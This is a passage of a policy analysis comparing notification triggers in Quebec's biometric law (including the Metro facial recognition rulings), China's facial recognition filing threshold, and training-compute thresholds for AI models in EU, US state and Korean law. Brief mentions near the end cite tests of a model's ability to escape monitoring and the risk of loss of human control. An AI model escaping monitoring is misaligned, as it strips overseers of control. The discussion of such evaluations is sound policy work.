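
### A purpose and an object

The duty in section 44 is triggered by the purpose of verifying or confirming identity. An organisation may not require people to undergo such a check by a process that captures biometric characteristics or measurements unless it has first told the commission and each person has expressly consented. The section sets no minimum notice period, so notice on the morning of first use would be early enough. The organisation must also use as few characteristics as possible, and only those that nobody can capture without the person's knowledge. It must destroy the captured data once it no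 longer has a reason to check the person's identity.

A biometric database triggers the 60-day notice requirement in section 45. Gowling WLG's *Quebec Biometric Legal Framework* points out that the law does not define "biometric database."

Many systems trigger both duties. A fingerprint time clock, for example, checks who is clocking in and keeps a template of each employee's fingerprint. But a door reader that compares a finger with a template stored only on the employee's own card verifies identity without any obvious database, so probably only section 44 applies. If a company has stored face templates but not yet used them, probably only the duty covering databases applies.

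The French and English versions of section 44 also differ. The French version prohibits *requiring* a biometric identity check without disclosure and consent, while the English version applies to any such check, required or not. An optional face login would need disclosure under the English version but arguably not under the French. Gowling WLG reports that the commission follows the French version.

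*Noteworthy Changes to Québec's Private Sector Privacy Law and Other Amendments* (Akinremi, Karamat and colleagues, 2023) dates the present duties to 22 September 2022, when amendments known as Law 25 took effect. Organisations already had to obtain consent and notify the commission of a biometric database. Law 25 added a 60-day minimum notice period for databases and a duty to disclose any process that uses biometrics to check identity, with or without a database. Gowling WLG says the notice is due 60 days before the database is created, but under the statute it is due 60 days before the database is put into service.

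The commission's guide to biometrics directs organisations to one declaration form for both duties. Question 24 covers express consent from everyone whose biometrics the organisation collects. Questions 25 and 26 cover how people can withdraw their consent and what other means of identification the organisation offers to those who refuse. All three concern consent, which only section 44 requires. An organisation that believes only section 45 applies to it must therefore either explain how it will get consent or leave these questions conspicuously unanswered.

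### The Metro case

On 6 September 2024, the Commission d’accès à l’information du Québec received notice from Metro, a company with 999 food shops and 639 pharmacies, of a pilot project against shoplifting and fraud in some of its shops. Staff would take images from surveillance video of past incidents that involved adults and had led to police intervention. Software would convert the faces into templates and store them with the images in a database. Cameras would film every visitor at the entrances and exits, and the software would convert each face, compare it with the database, and alert the shop's managers if it found a match. Metro planned to test two systems, one that measured 56 points on the face and one that used AI to generate a mathematical signature.

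The commission opened an investigation on 2 October and asked Metro not to start until it ended. Metro agreed on 17 October. On 1 November, four days before the standstill period ended, the commission warned that it might prohibit the database. It prohibited the database on 18 February 2025, 165 days after the notice. If Metro had refused to wait, section 45 would have allowed it to start on 5 November unless the commission had issued an order first.

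Metro accepted that section 45 applied. It disputed section 44, because that section would oblige it to obtain consent, and it made three arguments.

Metro's main argument was that section 44 covers only verifying or confirming identity, whereas its system would identify people. The commission replied that privacy law has quasi-constitutional status in Canada, so section 44 should be read broadly. It used the dictionary definition of "identity" as whatever lets someone recognise one person among others. On that reading, a system can verify identity without knowing anyone's name. *Identity Verification And Facial Recognition Systems* (Kashdaran, 2025) explains that the commission treated a search for one face among many as "verification" and a comparison of one face with one stored template as "confirmation".

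Metro also argued that no single step of its process met every condition in section 44. It said the software would capture biometric measurements when it made a template, and the later comparison would capture nothing new. The commission answered that fingerprint door readers and biometric time clocks work in the same stages, so this argument would exempt them too and leave section 44 with no practical effect.

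Finally, Metro argued that it already had the video lawfully and could reuse it without consent to prevent fraud. The commission held that filming a face and extracting a template from it are separate collections of personal information, so permission for the video did not extend to the template.

Metro's point about vocabulary had some merit, because the commission took its distinction from draft federal guidance, which calls the two kinds of comparison "identification" and "authentication", and the commission itself matched these terms to the words in section 44. But Metro's reading would, oddly, have required consent from an employee who knowingly puts a finger on a reader and not from a shopper whom a camera silently checks against a list of suspects.

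The commission still had to show that Metro *required* the check. In the key passage, translated in Torys' *Québec’s Commission de l’accès à l’information adopts a broad and liberal interpretation* (2025), the commission reasons that nobody could enter a shop without the system collecting and comparing their face. Metro's own form supported this. In answer to question 26, the company wrote that the only option for people who refused was to stay out of the pilot shops. It left question 24 blank, and its representative told the investigator that it was impossible to get express consent from suspects.

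The commission found that the lack of consent made the database a serious intrusion on privacy and prohibited Metro from putting it into service. Although section 44 never mentions watchlists, the decision leaves a shop almost no lawful way to run one using face recognition, because every visitor would have to consent and few people caught stealing will agree to let the shop recognise them next time.

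A second ruling shows how much depended on consent. On 1 April 2026 the commission decided that Metro's planned collection was "necessary" under the private-sector privacy law, according to National Law Review's *The CAI’s Facial Recognition Ruling* (2026). Metro had submitted incident logs and an estimate of roughly C$30 million in losses from external theft in 2024. The evidence that the technology worked was much weaker. One supplier said he "had no idea" how the system created its facial signatures, because he only resold it. Another could not give error rates because the algorithm belonged to someone else. The commission still accepted the project, subject to limits. Metro had agreed to use no more than ten shops, to keep templates only when they matched, and to delete data after 18 months at most. It must also report every six months for two years, covering false matches and bias in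 particular, according to Gowling WLG.

The 2026 ruling did not lift the 2025 prohibition, which was still under appeal at the Court of Québec in July 2026. The project therefore passes the necessity test but remains banned for lack of consent. If section 44 had not applied, the commission would apparently have approved the project with conditions.

### China's threshold of 100,000 faces

China requires notice only from organisations that store a large number of faces. The rule is Article 15 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), in force since 1 June 2025. In the official Chinese text, the duty begins once an organisation has stored the facial information of 100,000 people through facial recognition. The organisation then has 30 working days to file with the cyberspace authority at provincial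 level or above. Organisations that had reached that number before 1 June had until 14 July 2025, according to MLex's *China clarifies registrations for the use of facial recognition technology* (2025).

| | Quebec, section 44 | Quebec, section 45 | China, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Requiring a biometric identity check | Creating a biometric database | Storing faces through facial recognition |
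| Threshold | None | None | 100,000 people |
| Notice due | Before use | Promptly, and at least 60 days before service | Within 30 working days after reaching the threshold |
| Who must notify | Whoever requires the check | Not specified | Whoever decides the purpose and method |

China's threshold exempts small users. A Chinese dental practice whose 12 employees clock in by face does not have to file, while a similar practice in Quebec must submit a declaration. The threshold also means far fewer filings for the regulator to review. Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, has seen biometric disclosures rise by 206 percent over three years. But the Chinese threshold is based on the number of faces an organisation stores, which can be far smaller than the number it scans. Suppose a supermarket chain stores templates of 5,000 suspected thieves, checks a million shoppers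 a week against them, and deletes every template that does not match. On the most natural reading, it has stored 5,000 faces and does not have to file. Metro's project would probably have stayed below the threshold for the same reason.

The Chinese notice also comes late, because the duty arises only once a database is in use, or at least already holds many faces. A payment app that enrols 5,000 new people every working day could hold 250,000 faces by the time its filing is due. The authority can still inspect the app and demand changes, but people cannot replace their faces if the data has leaked in the meantime.

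An earlier draft of the rules would have required notice from many more organisations. Crowell & Moring's *Catch Up Fast* describes two triggers in the draft: any use of facial recognition in public places, and storage of more than 10,000 people's faces. Under the first, a supermarket would have had to give notice even for a single facial recognition camera. The final rules dropped that trigger and raised the storage threshold to 100,000 people. Baker McKenzie's *China* (2025) attributes the changes partly to a wish to avoid restricting the technology too much.

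Organisations below the threshold must still assess the effect on people's privacy before they process any faces with the technology, and keep the report for at least three years. They must also offer anyone who refuses facial recognition another way to prove their identity. The authority automatically receives the assessment only from organisations that reach the threshold, because the report is part of their filing. Research and algorithm training are exempt from the measures, so a developer could train a recognition system on millions of faces without filing under them.

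Counting people is also difficult. In *Practical Guidelines for Facial Recognition Filing in China*, Guo and Guo (2025) draw on their experience of helping companies with their first filings. They advise companies to count everyone across all their uses of facial recognition and remove duplicates, so that an employee who clocks in by face and pays for lunch by face counts once. To find such duplicates, a company may have to link records it would otherwise have kept apart, which conflicts with the rule's aim of protecting privacy.

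### Hard cases

The triggers differ in how they treat a system that deletes face templates after a few seconds. Section 44 applies to a process that captures biometrics to check identity, however briefly the organisation keeps them. Section 45 applies only to a database, and without a definition it is unclear whether a few seconds of storage creates one. This seldom matters in practice, because a recognition system usually needs a lasting set of reference faces, as Metro's did, and that set is a database. The wording matters more in China, where the official text counts stored faces, so a busy railway station that deletes them at once might never reach the threshold of 100,000 people. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted guidance on filing of facial recognition technology applications* instead describes the duty as applying once an organisation has "processed" 100,000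 people, which the same station could do in a day.

Age estimation falls outside most of these triggers. A camera can analyse a customer's face to estimate whether they are over 18 without identifying them. The commission's guide defines biometrics as techniques for determining or proving identity, and largely excludes emotion recognition and anonymous video analysis. Age estimation seems to belong with them. Fasken's *Biometrics Unpacked* (2023) explains that Quebec's privacy laws protect biometric information whether or not an organisation uses it in a biometric system, but those laws do not require organisations to notify the commission when they use it. The Chinese measures likewise define facial recognition as technology that distinguishes an individual's identity.

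The law is less clear if the age-checking company keeps the templates. The opening of section 45 covers the creation of a database for any purpose, but a later sentence on the commission's powers mentions measurements taken "to establish a person's identity". A company could argue that this exempts databases created for other purposes. According to openparliament.ca, Diane Poitras of the commission told a federal parliamentary committee that the obligations applied only where organisations used biometrics to verify identity. She added that the databases they reported had other uses as well. Some organisations evidently notify the commission when they may not have to, but a regulator can hardly rely on them to do so.

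When a supplier holds one database for many clients, it is not always clear who has to notify. Under section 44, the client must do so because it requires the identity check. Section 45 requires disclosure of a new database without specifying who must disclose it, and Gowling WLG notes that the law does not distinguish between a company that decides how to use data and one that only handles data on that company's behalf. Client and supplier could each assume that the other had notified. The commission's guide also addresses suppliers, but mainly so that they can advise their clients properly.

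The Chinese measures place the duty on whoever independently decides the purpose and method of processing, which is normally the client. If 50 clients each have 10,000 faces with the same supplier, the supplier holds up to 500,000 faces, but no client comes near the threshold. Guo and Guo report that it is uncertain whether the supplier must file. A thief who broke into the supplier's servers could take them all, so the rule works least well for the databases where a leak would do the most damage.

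Adding face search to a photo archive can turn it into a biometric database, even if no photographs are added. A newspaper with two million pictures might, for example, add a tool that finds everyone who resembles a chosen face. The Metro decision suggests that in Quebec the newspaper would create a biometric database when it ran the tool over the archive, because extracting a template is a separate collection from taking the picture. It would have to disclose the database at least 60 days before opening the search to users, but it might not notice that it had created one, especially if face search arrived in a routine software update. In China, Guo and Guo consider it unsettled whether photographs that a company does not use for recognition, such as those on staff badges, count towards the 100,000 threshold. Photographs in an archive searchable by face almost certainly would, so a large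 archive would pass the threshold as soon as face search was added. The newspaper would then have 30 working days to file, and could run the search in the meantime.

### The commission's 2026 recommendations

The latest five-year report by Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information reached the National Assembly on 11 June 2026 with 74 recommendations, according to the commission's press release, *Publication du rapport quinquennal 2026* (2026). The abridged version, *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), covers biometrics in recommendation 58. The commission wants legislators to move sections 44 and 45 from the information-technology law to the general privacy laws for public bodies, businesses and the health sector, for the sake of coherence and clarity.

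This is a modest proposal, because moving the sections alone would not change either trigger or define a biometric database. It could still help with the supplier problem if legislators also named the responsible party. The commission already recommends making the organisation with legal custody of the information responsible for privacy impact assessments.

Other recommendations would affect the hard cases indirectly. The commission wants the law to treat inferring personal information as collecting it, which could cover estimating someone's age from their face. It also wants to broaden the definition of personal information so that it no longer depends only on whether the information identifies someone. For age checks, it asks legislators to consider first whether a technique is proportionate and works. None of these recommendations would require a company that estimates ages to notify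 anyone.

The commission does propose one new notification duty. Data brokers, which are companies that collect and resell personal information, would have to declare any automated harvesting of data from the web. The commission also argues that procedural rules sometimes burden low-risk practices, yet allow risky ones to continue as long as the organisation follows the procedure. It therefore asks legislators to consider "upstream" controls on technologies that use personal information, and suggests product-safety law as a model.

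## Triggers set by training compute: AI models

Training compute is a quantity, like the tonnes of chlorine on a site, so laws that use it as a trigger avoid most of the arguments over definitions that arise in biometric law. It resembles the annual production figures in the Chemical Weapons Convention more than a stock, because it adds up the operations a developer runs over weeks or months. Unlike a tonne of chlorine, which is as poisonous now as it was when US officials drew up their list in 2007, a fixed amount of compute yields a more capable model almost every year, because developers find better ways to train.

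### Counting the operations

Developers estimate the number of operations used in training because data centres don't count them directly. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe two methods in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, one based on the model's parameters and the other on the hardware. A hypothetical model shows how both work.

The first method needs the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the number of tokens, which are the words and fragments of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the error. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

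training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures are close to those for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, which had 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens.

The second method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

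training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that they reach in practice. It is below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If the developer runs 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent utilisation for 70 days (about 6.05 million seconds), the total is 16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (6.05 × 10^6), or about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

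The two answers differ by about 8 percent. Agreement like this helps a regulator. The number of parameters comes from the engineers' design and the chip-hours come from data-centre logs or a cloud company's invoices, so a developer who wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify both consistently. Erben and colleagues list such agreement as one possible way to verify a declaration, but they warn that complex model designs are hard to measure and that the field has no standard method.

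Many recent models send each token through only part of the network. If the imaginary model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the first formula would give 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure and below the EU's threshold. The second method depends heavily on utilisation, and a developer who assumed 30 percent instead of 40 would report 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Many chips can also perform about twice as many operations a second if they use less precise numbers. An operation usually counts as one whatever its precision, so a developer who switches to lower precision can reach a threshold in about half the time without getting a better model.

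### What the EU guidelines count

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models count the computation used for later training as well as the main training run. Later training includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. The guidelines also count the computation a developer uses to produce synthetic data (training material written by a model). They exclude synthetic data that anyone can download and tests that only measure the model.

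These additions can decide whether the duty applies. For example, a smaller model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP in its main run, just below the EU threshold of 10^25. The developer then has the model generate 2 trillion tokens of practice answers and trains it on them. Generating the answers takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on them takes about six, or 1.2 × 10^24. This brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model exceeds the threshold only after its main run has ended.

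The guidelines let developers choose their estimation method, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. That seems reasonable given the uncertainties, but it makes the threshold less exact. The developer of the smaller model could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 and conclude that it had no duty to notify.

When another company modifies a model, the guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than about a third of the original's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model without taking on the provider's obligations, even though training a new model with that much compute would trigger the duty. The limit spares thousands of firms that make small adjustments, but it rises with the size of the original, so it allows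 the largest modifications to the most capable models.

### The US order and the rule that never took effect

For a little over a year, US developers had to report plans to train large models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to tell the Department of Commerce about this work, how it protected the finished parameters from theft, and what its safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold covered small but hazardous biological models that a single compute threshold would miss.

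Under a separate threshold, anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the worked example, had to report its location and computing power. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days, so officials would have known about any site that could train a reportable model in a month or less. A developer willing to take longer could use a smaller cluster. The 16,000 chips in the example would need about six months to reach 10^26 operations, and the developer would have to report the model but not the cluster.

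In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the threshold, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The department expected no more than 15 companies to have to report. Looking six months ahead would usually have given officials some warning, but a company that decided in late April to start training in June would not have had to report the run until mid-July. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule became final.

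The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun requiring developers to report information, including safety-test results, but the government published neither the reports nor a count of them. The reports probably dealt more with plans, security and tests than with finished models above the threshold of 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate that only two publicly available models had exceeded that threshold by April 2025, three months after the repeal.

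### The laws that use compute today

The EU AI Act uses training compute as evidence of danger. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the act presumes that it has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold. The developer has two weeks to give notice, but when that period starts depends on what the developer knows, so notice may come before training or well into it.

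California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier models", which all three define as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. None of the laws requires developers to announce a training run before starting it, and the threshold only determines which developers are covered. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the states, says the laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

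Illinois has gone furthest. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the law's requirements for developers, which are to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and register with the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also hire an independent auditor every year. Registration is the closest to advance notice because officials learn from it which companies to watch, but none of the listed duties requires a registered company to notify the state of its next model.

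California also comes close to requiring notice before a model is built. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency-services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A summary may reach the office before the model's public release, but only after the model has been built.

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also uses compute to decide who is covered. A decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. Operators of covered systems must identify and reduce risks, monitor for incidents and report the results to the science ministry.

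| Law | Compute threshold | Other tests | Notice before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence data | Separate threshold for clusters | Yes, within continuing reports on planned activity |
| Commerce rule proposed in 2024 (never final) | 10^26 | Separate threshold for clusters | Usually, in quarterly reports on the next six months |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission can designate models below the line | Only if the developer already knows the model will cross |
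| California | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | No |
| New York | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | No |
| Illinois | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | No |
| South Korea | 10^26 | How advanced and how risky the system is | No |

The states chose their approach deliberately. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains that California's law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy. That is a sensible aim for a first law, but the approach gives officials no opportunity to ask about a planned model while the developer is still deciding whether to build it.

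### How well compute stands in for danger

The main argument for using training compute as a trigger is still that a developer who has reserved the chips can estimate it before training. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that developers should have to notify the regulator when they commit resources to the main training run.

Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold excludes small builders. The worked example uses about 27 million chip-hours, which would cost about $54 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 about $140 million. A university laboratory is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident.

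California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The governor vetoed it in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics argued that a threshold the state could not update might eventually cover routine development while missing smaller, more efficiently trained models. There is now evidence for both predictions.

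The evidence that capable models can stay below the compute threshold comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that some of these models set performance records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in training methods. Nobody outside Anthropic is better placed to supply these figures.

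The statement covers most of the models, but perhaps not the strongest. backslashN (2026) reports a clarification in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. But a commenter in the same thread points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10^26, and guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5, needed about three times that. The total for some models could also be higher under the EU guidelines if larger models wrote part of their training data.

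Under California's law, a record-setting model trained with less than 10^26 operations does not need a transparency report at release, because that duty applies only to frontier models. A developer that has trained another model above the threshold still has its company-wide duties. Developers could stay just below the threshold on purpose, but better training methods can also keep them there unintentionally.

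Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent confidence interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. In April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2, respectively.

The forecast starts from the total amount of AI computing, which the authors expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume developers will spend 40 percent of it on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. To divide this training compute among models of different sizes, they use the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, which was Google's Gemini Ultra at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. They then draw simulated models from each size band until they have used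 up that band's share of the compute, and count how many exceed each threshold.

The forecast is sensitive to how much of the total compute goes into the single largest run. There will be fewer models if a few laboratories put nearly all of it into giant ones, and more if many companies train at similar scale. The forecast allows this share to vary from 5 to 50 percent, which is one reason its range is so wide. The count may be too low because the database leaves out obscure models, but the database also includes some models that will never be sold in Europe, so the EU threshold will not affect them. Anthropic's disclosure is another reason for caution, because if other developers also train strong models with less than 10^26 FLOP, fewer models may cross that line than forecast.

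A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models and catch unremarkable ones, largely because training methods, chip prices and budgets change. Better methods let a developer reach a given ability with less compute, so a capable model can fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips and larger budgets push unremarkable models above it. No single number fixes both problems, because raising the threshold would exempt more unremarkable models but miss more capable ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

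### Alternatives to a fixed line

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would subject relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation. Legislators and researchers have suggested at least four substitutes for or additions to training-compute thresholds, but the most accurate tend to give regulators the least warning.

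A threshold could be set relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around numbers like these. But it would need to know the size of the largest run, which the developer may keep secret. Other developers would also need to know it to tell whether the duty applied to them.

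A threshold that moves with the largest training run can also release a model from the law even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose the rule covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, which used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is covered. If a competitor then trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the first model drops out, though it is no less dangerous. Most of the Claude models from 2026 would also drop out. The rule keeps the caseload steady, but it still relies on compute, which is an imperfect proxy for danger.

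A trigger can also depend on the developer's revenue, which is easy to check because companies already report it for other reasons. All three US states use a $500 million revenue test to reserve their heavier duties for large businesses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes how Illinois combines the two tests, using compute to define the model and revenue to define the "large frontier developer". According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), only a few companies and models may meet the thresholds at present.

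Revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build, however. A new laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and no product could train one of the strongest models in the world while its revenue remained below $500 million. Spending on training would be a better test, but a fixed dollar threshold covers fewer models as computing prices fall. SB 1047 would have covered only models that met both a compute test and a cost test. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and would have met both. At $1, the same run would cost about $70 million and would not have met the cost test.

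Measured capability is the most direct trigger because it concerns what the model can do. A law could, for example, require notice when a model passes a test of its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposes combining tests of a model's final capabilities and its ability to escape monitoring with a measure of how far AI takes part in developing new systems. The proposal would also place independent evaluators inside the laboratories.

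Capability is a poor trigger for a duty to notify before building, because a developer can't test a model that does not exist. It can test early versions during training, but the notice would then come after it had committed most of the money. Capability works better as a trigger for duties that apply before release, or for closer scrutiny of a model the developer has already declared.

The newest suggestion is to use pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity by raising e to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.08 gives a perplexity of about 8, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal from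 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for laboratories to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Pachocki's proposal concerns voluntary promises, but the measure has two advantages for a law. It reflects improvements in pretraining methods that a count of operations misses, and Kaplan writes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Before starting, a developer might therefore notify a regulator of the loss it expects. The regulator would have to trust the developer's forecast or learn to make its own.

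The main weakness is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. The tests used different settings, so small gaps mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to dismiss.

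METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025, without an equivalent acceleration in capabilities. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so a regulator could compare their figures only if it chose a common set. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

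Compute is therefore hard to replace as the first trigger. The threshold should probably be low and carry a light duty, with capability tests deciding which models face heavier ones. Covering too many models does little harm if developers only have to send a short notice. Even the upper end of Kumar and Manning's forecast, a cumulative 306 models above 10^25 FLOP through 2028, is far fewer than the 36,811 facilities that filed the US chemical-security form. Missing a model is more serious, because the regulator may not learn about it until release. This argument applies only to notice, and it weakens as a law attaches audits or other expensive duties to the same threshold.

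### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

The cost of those duties is in dispute in Washington. On 16 October 2026 Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one in the state laws.

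Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically assess a laboratory and its frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

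David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects mainly to the level of the threshold. In October he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He returned to the point on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, and that well-funded companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than the smaller competitors who would also have to pay them.

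Sacks is right about the trend. If the threshold stays fixed, the law will cover more developers every year, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from about 30 models to 165 in less than four years. A company that spends $14 million on a training run can easily send a notice, but it may struggle to pay for repeated independent evaluations. Suspicion is also fair when a large company writes rules that its smaller rivals would find harder to meet. But "most of Silicon Valley" goes further than the forecast, which counts models worldwide, and one developer often releases several.

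The hundredfold gap seems less certain. Four days after the November remarks, Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. For those models the gap is less than tenfold, and a threshold of 10^26 would exclude them. This is the best argument for the lower number, because a law on frontier models would be hard to defend if it left out most of a leading laboratory's models. Supporters also have substantive arguments. Amodei cites biological attacks and loss of human control among the dangers, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft would put into law "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

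As a compromise, Congress could keep 10^25 as the trigger for a simple notice and require evaluations only from developers above a revenue or spending threshold, much as the states reserve their heavier duties for large companies. It could also order regular reviews of the 10^25 figure, as Erben and colleagues recommend for the EU's threshold.

Advocates of stricter regulation object instead to the limits on the government's power to block a model, which changing the compute threshold would not fix. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, figures that also appear in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much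 weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft after the backlash. For notification before building, the 72-hour report matters more than the compute threshold. The report follows a completed assessment, so the evaluators must already have a model to test, and by then the developer has used most of the compute that triggers the law.

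## When the notice falls due

A law can require notice at almost any point between the decision to build a capability and its public release. Over that time, the builder's plans become firmer and the regulator can influence less.

| Moment | What an authority can still change | How firm the plans are | A rule or proposal that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Whether the project goes ahead, where, and to what design | Loose; size, design and budget may all change | Current nuclear rule (modified Code 3.1) |
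| Commitment of money | Design and scale, though the builder may lose deposits | Fairly firm | Erben and colleagues' proposal for AI models |
| Start of construction | Whatever the builder has not yet built | Firm | Seveso III, which requires notice beforehand |
| Start of operation | Whether and how the builder uses the thing | Very firm | Quebec's section 45 and the original nuclear rule, which count back from first use |
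| Threshold crossed | Further growth and later use | The crossing is a fact | China's rule on stored faces |
| Release | Who can use it, and on what terms | Complete | California's transparency reports |

Projects can reach the threshold for notice at different stages. A large AI model crosses it partway through training, the equivalent of construction, while a face database usually reaches China's threshold after it is in use.

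Many laws, including Quebec's section 45 and the US new-chemicals law, set the notice deadline a certain number of days before first use or manufacture, so the builder may have finished building before it notifies the authority. The authority can still forbid use, but officials are likely to hesitate because the builder would lose its investment. The nuclear rule used to work this way, and its history is the best evidence of what happens when a regulator makes the deadline earlier.

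### The nuclear rule and why it moved

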